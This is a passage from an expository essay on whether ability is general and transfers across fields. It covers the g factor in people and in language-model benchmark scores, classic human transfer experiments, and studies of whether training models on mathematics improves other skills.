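Tilt may predict where exceptionally talented people succeed because it influences which field they choose, so this finding doesn't show that their talent is specialised. Suppose Maya scores 700 in mathematics and 600 on the verbal part, and Leo scores 500 and 580. Maya has the better verbal score, yet her tilt predicts science and Leo's predicts writing. If Maya becomes an engineer, we learn that she followed her greatest strength or her interests, not that she would have written worse novels than Leo. We can therefore learn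 a good deal from the study about which fields talented people enter, but much less about portability, or how well they would have done in other fields. The researchers also ran educational programmes for gifted children, so some of the participants' success may be due to the extra help.

Some evidence also suggests that abilities correlate less at high levels. Spearman suspected this, and in 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported that mental tests correlate most strongly among people with low IQs, but the correlations stay positive at every level. If they do weaken near the top, a mathematician four standard deviations above average should be expected to be less than two above average in biology, the figure used in the first section's example.

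Correlations between test scores are easy to misread because of range restriction. If two tests correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, they will correlate at only about 0.18 among people in the top 1% on the first test, even if those people's abilities are connected in the same way as everyone else's. So it isn't surprising if a mathematics department's best mathematicians aren't its best writers, and this tells us very little about whether ability is general.

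### Rival explanations of the factor

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that powers every task. Later psychologists who also took g to be something real in the brain have suggested that it is the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, or a particular network of brain regions. But the correlations could arise without any such thing, and there are at least three well-developed accounts of how.

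The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's sampling model of 1916. Thomson supposed that the mind has many small components, which he called bonds, and that any test uses some of them. Say there are 1,000 bonds, and a person's strength in one doesn't predict their strength in another. If a vocabulary test uses a random 640 of them and an arithmetic test uses a random 490, the tests will share about 314 on average. If all the bonds count equally, the correlation between the tests is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of 640 × 490, or about 0.56.

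This is the same correlation that loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 produced. A shape puzzle that used 360 of the bonds would have correlations of 0.48 and 0.42 with the other two tests, the same values as before. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether they came from Thomson's thousand unrelated bonds or Spearman's single general ability.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by the way children develop. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from books, and reading then improves her reasoning, which helps her work out the meaning of new words. In a simple version with two abilities, each would reach its own natural limit if it grew alone, and the two limits are unrelated. The finished abilities are

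x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

where K is the natural limit and m is how much each ability helps the other. If m is 0.25 and the limits vary equally, the finished abilities correlate at 0.47, which is about what psychologists observe in people. No general ability was there at the start.

Process overlap theory, from Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016), is more specific than Thomson's model about what the tests share. In this theory, a person needs both a few general processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, and skills particular to the task to do well on nearly any test. Someone who loses track of a problem halfway through will fail it however good their arithmetic is, so weak general processes lower scores on nearly every test. People with strong general processes rarely fail for that reason, so their scores depend more on their particular skills.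 The theory therefore predicts that abilities will correlate less among the most able people, which fits Detterman and Daniel's result.

A strong factor wouldn't prove Spearman right. If every test used 90% of Thomson's bonds, every pair of tests would correlate at 0.9 even without a single faculty of intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical pattern, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes it. The pattern is about as well established as anything in psychology, but a single capacity is only one of several possible explanations for it.

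The theories make the same predictions about which people will score well, but they have different implications for transfer. On Thomson's view, practicing one task should help with another only to the extent that both use the same bonds. Mutualism seems to require that learning one thing helps with quite different things, but experiments that train people on one task have mostly failed to find this. Defenders of mutualism can reply that the effects build up over a whole childhood, far longer than any of these experiments.

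### The same analysis on language models

Researchers can run a factor analysis on language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues did this with 29 models and 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic" and that three factors explained them better than one: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (skill at predicting text). Together the three accounted for 82% of the variance.

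That study is weak evidence against a general factor. It included only 29 models, and the fit was poor by the usual standards. The three factors were also positively correlated (between 0.22 and 0.51), as broad abilities are in people, so there could be a general factor above them. The study's more interesting result is that models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. Improving one ability may therefore have damaged another, although the models differed in other ways too.

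Ilić and Gignac used far more data, downloading the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removing near-copies to leave 591. All the correlations between scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge were positive, with an average of 0.73. One general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The scores didn't fit the four broad abilities that psychologists find in people, which Ilić and Gignac had expected to find beneath the general factor. Knowledge and reading merged into a single ability.

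So the general factor seems to be stronger in language models than in people, though Ilić and Gignac give reasons for caution. Many of their tests were very long, which makes scores more reliable and so raises correlations. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the tests involved spatial reasoning, and nine of the 12 came from a single multiple-choice exam, so a model good at that format would have had an advantage on most of them. Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only what the models have learned.

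Two studies from 2026 found that one factor accounted for an even larger share of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a share of 75%. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks, and found a share of 90%.

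| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (one component) |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted total that accounts for the most variance, including some that is specific to each test. It always gives a larger share than a factor analysis of the same scores. For the vocabulary, arithmetic and shape tests above, factor analysis gives 50% and principal component analysis gives 66%. With Ilić and Gignac's average correlation, Krakauer's method would give about 75%.

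The factor in language models may also differ from the factor in people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. In people, this is among the best single measures of g. In the models, scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with average scores on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, and the result is partly due to models reading pictures less well than text. Still, it is a reason not to assume that whatever correlates with general ability in people will also do so in models.

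### The rise and fall of G

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a drop in the share of variance in scores that one component explained. He compared seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 with seven released in the following six months. The share fell from 92% to 77%, while average scores rose from 59% to 80%. A model in the earlier group that was ahead on one benchmark was nearly always ahead on the others, but the later models' strengths differed more.

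Krakauer thinks this happened because companies stopped training their models in the same way. At first they all trained bigger versions of similar models on more text. Then some began to specialise in code, or in working through long chains of reasoning before answering. This is plausible, but with only seven models per group, a difference of this size could be chance. Range restriction may also have contributed. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together and the correlations weaken, regardless of what has happened to the models' abilities.

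He also claims that, apart from the general factor, models get better at one skill by getting worse at another. When he removed the factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But removing the factor would produce roughly that average even if no skill interfered with another. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. The resulting scores add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on at least one other. With five equally weighted tests of equal spread, the average correlation would be about −0.25. Burnell and colleagues' result on instruction training is better evidence of a trade-off, because their method doesn't force one to appear.

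### Whether size and date explain the result

If a group of people aged from five to 25 took tests of reading, arithmetic and drawing, their scores would all be closely correlated. The scores would also correlate with shoe size, because both tend to increase as children grow up. Psychologists therefore compare people with others of the same age, to avoid mistaking the effects of age for general intelligence.

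Samples of language models are much like that mixed group. The models in Burnell and colleagues' study had from about 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training. Larger and newer models usually have larger training budgets, and they tend to be better at everything. These differences alone can produce a general factor. If scores on two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with size and are otherwise unrelated, they'll correlate with each other at 0.49, about as strongly as mental tests do in people.

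Model size clearly accounts for some of the correlation between language models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, so a straight-line fit on size explains about 29% of the factor's variance. Most of the gain with size came below ten billion parameters. In Burnell and colleagues' study, size correlated with all three factors.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested whether model size alone explains the correlations between scores on different tasks. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including spotting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each task, he fitted a curve predicting a model's score from its size, then recorded how far each model was above or below the curve. If size alone explained the correlations, a model that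 beat the prediction on one task would be no more likely than any other to beat it on the rest.

The average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so a model that is good for its size at one task still tends to be good for its size at others. The remaining correlation is about as strong as the one between mental tests in people.

Kearns nevertheless argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared across tasks. When he included size in the analysis and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and ceiling effects, three smaller factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he rescaled the scores and left size out. The rescaling seems to have broken up the large factor, so this result doesn't show that the factor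 reflected size.

Another of Kearns's results counts against that reading. He hid one task at a time and tried to predict the best models' scores on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for predictions from the abilities he had estimated using the other tasks. A model's performance on other tasks therefore predicts its score on a new task of this kind much better than the model's size does.

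Release date doesn't fully explain the correlations either. Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark's scores, so that he compared each model with what its release date would predict. All the correlations stayed positive, and the share of variance that one component explained fell from 90% to 77%.

However, none of these five studies controls for size, training budget and date together, and each control is imperfect on its own. Two models with seven billion parameters, for example, can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text. Many models on public leaderboards are also adaptations of the same few originals. If one original was unusually good, all its adaptations will look good for their size on every task, and researchers who count them separately will overestimate the correlation.

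However, larger models may do better on every benchmark because size gives them a general reasoning skill. If so, controlling for size removes part of what the researchers are looking for. Statistics on finished models can't distinguish this possibility from the possibility that larger models have simply learned more about each subject.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the search for an underlying trait and measuring only how well models do across a wide range of tasks. They point out that an engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without believing in "athletic intelligence". They are right that we can measure breadth without knowing its cause, but their formula needs work because it rewards models whose successes fall within a narrow range of difficulty. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and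 nothing harder would count as about 30 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10.

The cause does matter for deciding whether learning transfers. As with Ruth and Tom, scores in different subjects can be closely correlated without any transfer between them. For language models the reason could be money, since a developer with a large budget can buy more text, practice problems and computing time for every field at once. We would expect to see the general factor in language models whether skills transferred between fields or developers had paid for each skill separately.

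## Experiments that train people on one task and test them on another

Psychologists have been training people on one task and testing them on another since 1901. They have mostly found that people get better at what they practised and at very similar tasks, but not at much else. The clearest exceptions are schooling and lessons in statistics.

### The shared-elements theory

In 1900 many teachers believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened general faculties like memory and attention, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth doubted that such faculties existed. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), they had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*, and tested them before and after on marking other things. In another experiment, six people guessed the areas of rectangles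 of between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. They became much more accurate, but with one exception they improved less on other shapes than on shapes like those they had practised. Some didn't improve on the tests at all.

Skill sometimes failed to spread even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres when estimating an area of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. This difference rests on about ten guesses at each size, so it could be luck, but Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that such jumps were too common overall to be due to chance.

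They concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use it to judge a triangle. Someone who has learned that they usually guess too low can correct for this with any shape. The theory predicts that near transfer will be common and far transfer rare.

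The theory doesn't define what counts as an element. The children described in the first section who heard how water bends light threw darts better at a new depth. One can say that the explanation was an element the two depths shared. But if an abstract principle can be an element, then very different tasks can share one, and the theory can explain almost any case of transfer after the fact.

Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that they had measured only how well people did the second task, not how fast they could learn it. Latin might give Ruth no immediate skill in chemistry but still let her learn chemistry in 400 hours instead of 500. Most later experiments don't measure learning speed either.

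### The fortress and the tumour

People can fail to notice that two tasks share a solution. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue on the way to it. A weak ray would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

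Some of the students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time. The table shows what share of students in several of the experiments found the matching solution to the medical problem.

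| What the students had | Share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| Story memorised along with two irrelevant ones, no hint | 20% |
| Story memorised alone, no hint | 41% |
| Story in front of them, with a hint to use it | 76% |
| Story memorised along with two irrelevant ones, with a hint | 92% |

The hint said only that one of the earlier stories might help, not which one or how. Gick and Holyoak had chosen at random which students got the hint, and both groups remembered the fortress story equally well. So the students without a hint had the knowledge they needed, but most didn't see that it applied. Twelve of the 15 said it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories. Three found the solution, but probably only one got it from the fortress story.

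Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) used the same reasoning to separate the ability to notice an analogy from the ability to apply it. A person needs both to succeed before a hint, but only the second after it. Bauernschmidt repeated the original experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides the process into three steps: students must recognise that something they know is relevant, recall it accurately, and apply it.

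Even the 92% overstates how often people would transfer a solution in real work. A student who has read three stories can try each in turn, but a scientist with a hard problem can't try everything they have learned. A mathematician who joined a group of biologists might therefore know a technique that would solve the biologists' problem but never think of using it without a hint, such as a colleague remarking on the resemblance.

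The experiment may underestimate people. The groups were small, so the difference between 20% and 41% could be due to chance. The students also thought they were doing a memory test, which may have made them concentrate on the story's wording instead of its idea. But working out the general's plan for themselves didn't seem to help. In another experiment, 22 of 45 students thought of splitting the army, and only nine of those 22 then split the rays, even though the instructions suggested using the first problem.

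The story also narrowed people's thinking. Of the students who hadn't read it, 28% suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read it and received the hint.

### The student who remembered 79 digits

The first section described a student who memorised long strings of digits by turning them into running times. Chase and Ericsson (1979) explain in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* that the running times alone can't account for his performance. Most people can hold about seven items in mind, so with up to four digits in each item, they should reach 28 digits at most. The student got further by arranging his groups of digits into larger groups, and later arranging those into still larger ones, with no more than four parts in any group. He reached 38 digits after about six months. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) report in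 *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* that he eventually reached 79, after more than 230 hours of practice.

On other memory tests that used digits, he did as well as memory experts who had trained all their lives. But his skill didn't extend to letters. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory hadn't grown and that he had learned to use his long-term memory instead, as chess masters do with positions.

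Other people could learn the method, though. The researchers taught it to a second runner, who after about 75 hours was doing better than the first had at that stage. A third person invented her own code based on dates and times, in which 9365342 became 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. She never arranged her groups into larger ones, got stuck at about 18 digits, and eventually gave up.

This is a very clear example of a skill that didn't transfer, but the letter test lasted only one session, after three months of practice, and nobody gave the student a few months to develop a system for letters. He might have built one much faster than a beginner, since he already knew how to arrange groups into larger groups.

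### Training meant to raise general ability

Unlike the digit experiment, many later experiments tried to make people cleverer. Several trained working memory, the system that holds and manipulates information during a task. People with better working memory tend to do better at reasoning, mathematics and reading, so it seemed that improving working memory might improve all three. In one influential experiment, people who practised a working-memory task later did better on Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzle from the previous section. Other researchers hoped that chess or music lessons would have a similar effect.

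Sala and Gobet combined the experiments on children and found that the results depended heavily on the comparison group. A passive control group carries on as normal, while an active control group does some other new activity, so its members also get attention, novelty and perhaps an expectation of doing better. The table gives the trained children's average advantage in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, 0.1 of a standard deviation is 1.5 points.

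| Training and what it was meant to improve | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music, on other abilities and schoolwork | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, on other abilities and schoolwork | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The advantage in other abilities and schoolwork almost disappears when trained people are compared with active controls, so most of it probably came from being in a special programme rather than from the training itself. The improvement on other memory tasks is the same against both kinds of control group, which means that comparisons with active controls can detect a real effect.

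For chess the average effect was 0.34, or about five IQ points, but only one of those studies had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10. Sala and Gobet (2019), in *Cognitive training does not enhance general cognition*, knew of four studies that compared chess with another activity, and none found a significant benefit. They also cite a study in which twins who had trained in music had the same IQ as their twins who hadn't. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that music lessons make people cleverer, because twins share a home and many or all of their genes.

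Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, a method called second-order meta-analysis. They covered children, adults and older people, and added video games and games that involve physical exercise. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks. The average effect on everything else was zero when they included only comparisons with active controls and corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish successes and leave out failures.

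The correction matters because the experiments are so small. A typical one has about 20 people per group, so a difference usually has to exceed 0.6 of a standard deviation, or about nine IQ points, to be statistically significant. If the true effect were two points, any significant benefit found in a study this small would be several times too large. Sala and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 of a standard deviation would take about 175 people per group, and almost no study has had that many.

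They conclude that the failure of skills to generalise is "an invariant of human cognition". This is too strong, because although their evidence is good for the kinds of training they covered, these were mostly short programmes of drills, games or lessons, which don't represent everything a person can learn.

### The dispute over music

In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2021) think Sala and Gobet underestimated the effect of music training. They reanalysed the data from a larger review that Sala and Gobet published in 2020, which covered 54 studies and almost 7,000 children. In that review, music training had an average effect of 0.18, which fell to 0.06 in comparisons with active controls.

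Bigand and Tillmann object that some of the active control groups weren't a fair comparison. In several studies, the control group practised the sounds of language while the other group learned music, and then both were tested on the sounds of language. The control group needed only near transfer to do well, while the music group needed far transfer. If both groups improve equally, the calculated effect of music is zero, even though the music lessons may have worked.

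They removed 21 such results, then studies that hadn't tested the children beforehand, and then a few outliers. This left an effect of 0.23, or about 3.5 IQ points. Two other recent meta-analyses found 0.26 and 0.28, but they aren't independent confirmation because they use many of the same experiments.

The objection to those 21 comparisons is sound, but the figure of 0.23 doesn't settle the matter, because it mixes active and passive controls. After Bigand and Tillmann removed the unfair comparisons, about three-fifths of the remaining results still came from studies with passive controls, which Sala and Gobet distrust. Bigand and Tillmann reply that the type of control group no longer made a significant difference, but with so few studies a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. A rough calculation from their published averages, ignoring differences in study size, gives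 about 0.10 for the fair comparisons with active controls.

Music lessons may therefore raise children's scores by a point or two. If they do, Sala and colleagues were wrong to call the absence of transfer an invariant, but the gain is far too small to make a good musician good at chemistry.

### Schooling

The best evidence that learning can improve a wide range of abilities comes from ordinary schools. People who spend longer in education have higher IQs, but this could be because cleverer people stay on. Researchers can't randomly assign children to leave school early, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, collected studies that used one of three substitutes for random assignment:

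- *Earlier scores*. Researchers compare people who had the same test scores when young but then spent different amounts of time in education.
- *Changes in the law*. In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, and different municipalities did so at different times. Men whose municipality had already made the change could be compared with men whose municipality hadn't, using the test they all took on entering military service. Each extra year of school raised their scores by about 3.7 IQ points.
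- *Birthday cut-offs*. A child born just before the cut-off date for starting school will be a year ahead of a child born just after it, though they are almost the same age. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school improved scores on all twelve tests, by about twice as much as a year of age did.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that an extra year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points across 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people. The gains appeared in every broad kind of ability they tested and lasted into old age.

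Each method has a different weakness. People who stay in education may be more ambitious than others with the same early scores, a new law may come with better teachers, and some parents get around the cut-off date. Because these weaknesses differ, they are unlikely to have all produced the same false result.

It is less clear how much of this is far transfer. About a third of the results came from tests of skills that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The rest came from tests of abilities like reasoning, memory and speed, which are further from the lessons.

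Schooling could produce these gains without strengthening a single general ability. In Thomson's model from the previous section, every test draws on many small components of the mind. A year of school might strengthen a few hundred of them, which would raise scores on nearly every test, while a working-memory drill might strengthen only a handful. On this account, schooling improves many abilities because it teaches many things, for roughly a thousand hours a year, and Thorndike and Woodworth could still be right about how each piece of learning transfers to other tasks.

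A year or two of school also can't explain most of the differences between people. The studies mostly compare people whose education differs by one or a few years, so we can't multiply the gain from a year by twelve to find the effect of a whole childhood at school.

### Teaching statistical reasoning

Schooling may have broad effects because it covers so much. Richard Nisbett and colleagues argued in *Teaching Reasoning* (1987) that a single idea can also be useful in many fields. Their main example is the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones.

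Baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the next season. If you ask people why, many will say that success went to his head. Someone who understands the law of large numbers may point out that one brilliant season is a small sample, and that the winner was probably lucky as well as good.

In experiments from 1986, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett found that a short lesson on the principle improved people's answers to everyday questions of this sort. People who had seen worked examples of only one type of problem improved about as much on other types. The researchers also telephoned students on a statistics course under the guise of a sports survey. Students called near the end of the course gave more statistical answers than those called near the beginning, though the callers didn't mention statistics.

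Unlike most readers of the fortress story, these students used an idea in a new setting without a hint. One likely reason is that they had learned a general rule, while the readers had seen only one example. But the benefit fades with time. When Fong and Nisbett tested people two weeks after training, those who had trained on a different type of problem did worse than those who had trained on the same type, though still better than people with no training.

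The effect also depends on the subject studied. Nisbett and colleagues found that two years of graduate study in psychology greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday life, while two years of chemistry improved it very little. Psychologists deal with noisy data much more often than chemists do. A great scientist's training may therefore be useful in another field only if the principles it taught apply to problems there.

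### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have disagreed for decades about how to interpret this literature. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some think transfer is very hard to find, others think it is everywhere if you know where to look, and a few think the concept is unworkable.

Part of the explanation is that they are asking about different things, as the nine dimensions that Barnett and Ceci set out in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* make clear. Three of them concern what a person has to transfer:

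- the skill itself, which can be anything from a fixed routine to a general principle
- the kind of improvement that the test measures, such as speed, accuracy or a better choice of method
- the demands on memory, since a person may have to think of the right idea unprompted or may only have to carry it out

The other six concern how far the new situation is from the old one: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or together, and the form the task takes, such as speech or writing.

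The fortress experiment and the telephone survey both required people to recall an idea in a different field without being prompted. The survey looks harder on several other dimensions, because the students were at home, not in class, and thought the call was about sport. But they had learned a principle, while readers of the fortress story had learned a particular solution. The hint in the fortress experiment changed only the demands on memory, yet it raised the success rate from 20% to 92%. Barnett and Ceci object to a single figure for far transfer because of differences like these.

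This objection applies less to meta-analyses of working-memory training, because the programmes and tests in them are fairly similar. Their near-zero average is evidence about such programmes, but not about lessons in statistics, which teach a different kind of skill.

Some studies find no transfer because the participants didn't learn the first task well enough. In the 1980s, researchers hoped that teaching children the programming language Logo would make them better at solving problems in general. Many early studies found no benefit, but the researchers hadn't checked how much Logo the children knew. When later researchers checked, they found that many of the children hadn't learned enough to have anything to transfer.

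Hardly anyone has tested some combinations of these dimensions. For example, Chen and Klahr say that researchers have barely studied whether children can apply what they learned in a very different setting after a long delay. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but they would test the kind of transfer a scientist needs when changing fields in middle age.

### Short training and long careers

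Most participants in these experiments were children or undergraduates, and few trained for long. The student who memorised digits practised for about 230 hours, which is a long time for a laboratory study. Ericsson and Charness (1994) say in *Expert Performance* that elite performers usually start very young and practise intensively every day for more than ten years. Three hours a day for ten years is almost 11,000 hours, nearly fifty times as much as that student practised.

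We can't tell from the short experiments whether those extra hours would make a skill easier or harder to transfer. Long practice might make it harder. Sala and Gobet think that the more specialised two skills become, the less they overlap, so a grandmaster's knowledge of openings should be even less use in chemistry than a beginner's knowledge of the rules. But a mathematician with thirty years of experience knows many more general principles than a student who has had one lesson, and has had much more practice at recognising when they apply.

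Averages are also a poor guide to exceptional people. In the fortress experiment, one student in 15 probably noticed the analogy and used it without help. If people who make great discoveries are unusually good at noticing and using analogies, an experiment on ordinary students would show only that most people lack this skill. One student in an earlier experiment said he had solved the tumour problem by remembering an advertisement for a company that repaired expensive light bulbs by aiming lasers at the broken filament from several angles.

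## Experiments that train language models in one field and test them in another

Researchers can copy a language model, give one copy extra training in one field, and test both copies in another. This is like copying a student, teaching Latin to only one of the copies, and testing both in chemistry. Because the models start out identical, a difference in talent can't explain a gap in their scores, and the gap shows how much the extra training helped. Researchers also choose every problem in that training and can test each copy in every field before and after it. The experiments also avoid a problem with human studies, where students may do better just because they enjoy being in a special programme.

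Developers rarely publish their pretraining text, so a model may already have read a great deal about a field that is supposed to be new to it. A model can also fail a test because it gives its answers in the wrong format, and then improve simply by learning the right one.

### The Transferability Index

Developers often train models on mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether this makes models better at anything else. They tested more than 20 open models that were strong in mathematics, along with the models these had been built from, on 12 benchmarks in three groups:

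- *Mathematics*: four sets of problems, including two years of the AIME, an American competition for school students.
- *Other reasoning*: coding, graduate-level science, planning, and exams for health workers.
- *Non-reasoning*: questions about a passage, instructions about format, spotting false statements, and common sense about time.

For each group they calculated the average relative gain:

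gain = average of (new score − old score) ÷ old score

The Transferability Index compares the gain in another group with the gain in mathematics:

index = gain in the other group ÷ gain in mathematics × 100

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its other reasoning scores by 10%, its index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks as it got better at mathematics.

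Huan and colleagues list the index for 15 models. All nine models trained by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. The two methods differed less on other reasoning tasks, where 14 of the 15 models had a positive index.

These models also differed in size and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and rewarded the other when its own solutions reached the right final answer.

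| Average score | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The published average for reinforcement learning on other reasoning is 60.0%, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

The copy that learned from its own attempts improved in all three groups, although it had trained only on mathematics. The copy that learned by imitation lost more than half its score on non-reasoning tasks.

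The index is less reliable than these averages, because a very low starting score produces a huge relative gain. Most of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%. The test is multiple-choice, and guessing would normally earn more than 10.7%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later measured the same untrained model at 54.3%, so it could probably answer many of the questions but didn't give the answers in the expected form. Huan and colleagues report an index for other reasoning of about 80 for reinforcement learning and 69 for supervised fine-tuning. Recalculated from their scores without the planning test, the indexes are 15 and roughly zero.

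A version of Meta's Llama model has an index of 76, one of the highest for non-reasoning tasks, almost entirely because of an even smaller rise on one test, from 0.2% to 0.7%. It got worse on two of the other three tests.

### Why imitation might transfer less

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning because it changes a model less. They counted the places where a trained model used a different word from the one the original model rated most likely. On a word problem about weights, there were 15 such places after reinforcement learning and 390 after supervised fine-tuning. When they asked for a resignation email, the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote one, while the one trained with supervised fine-tuning reasoned repetitively about the instructions for thousands of words.

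The imitating model may therefore have acquired a bad habit without losing much knowledge. The test on spotting false statements asks for a yes or a no, so guessing would score about 50%. The imitating model scored 2.3%, almost certainly because it usually failed to give a clear answer.

The learning rate, which controls how much each round of training adjusts a model, was also 50 times as high for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the damage may therefore have come from larger adjustments rather than from imitation itself.

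Results from on-policy distillation suggest that skills learned by imitation can transfer to another field. In this hybrid method, a student model writes its own solutions and learns to imitate a teacher model, which rates each word. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* to train students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems alone. The students approached their teachers' level in coding too, but mainly when teacher and student came from the same original model. A stronger teacher from a different family produced a weaker student.

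How far the training text is from what a model would write anyway may therefore matter more than whether the model learns by imitation. But this is an unusual kind of transfer, because the students were picking up a coding ability that their teachers already had. The training could also do harm. One student whose teacher was worse at science than it was scored lower in science after training than before.

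### Transfer that works in one direction

Other studies found that even gains from reinforcement learning transfer narrowly. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained this way with their predecessors on 16 benchmarks. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the models had trained in and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. But eight of the 18 got worse even in their own field, so they had no gain to transfer, like the children who hadn't learned enough Logo.

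In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems of one kind: mathematics, coding, or questions that rely on knowledge of other subjects. Overall, none of the copies improved significantly outside its own field. The mathematics copy got better at coding but worse at questions about subjects such as law, finance and medicine. The coding copy also got worse at these. The knowledge copy got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge questions.

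Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding share a structured way of reasoning, and that the looser reasoning needed for law or medicine includes this structured kind. The first idea is plausible, but the second is hard to accept because the knowledge copy hadn't improved at the looser kind of reasoning and so had no such improvement to transfer. The result also depended on the model. When Hu and colleagues gave the mathematics training to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its scores outside mathematics rose by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points.

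Training on mathematics doesn't always improve coding either. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems. Its average score on logic puzzles rose from 9% to 24%, but its average on coding fell from 67% to 61%.

Some of the individual results behind these averages are odd. The model's score rose from 70% to 82% on one coding test and fell from 65% to 39% on the other. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have made the model both much better and much worse at writing short programs, so it may have changed how the model laid out its answers. The improvement on puzzles is also suspect. On one of the two puzzle tests, the model scored 0.3% before training on code and 31% after it. A version of the same model that had already learned to follow instructions scored 31.5% without any of this training.

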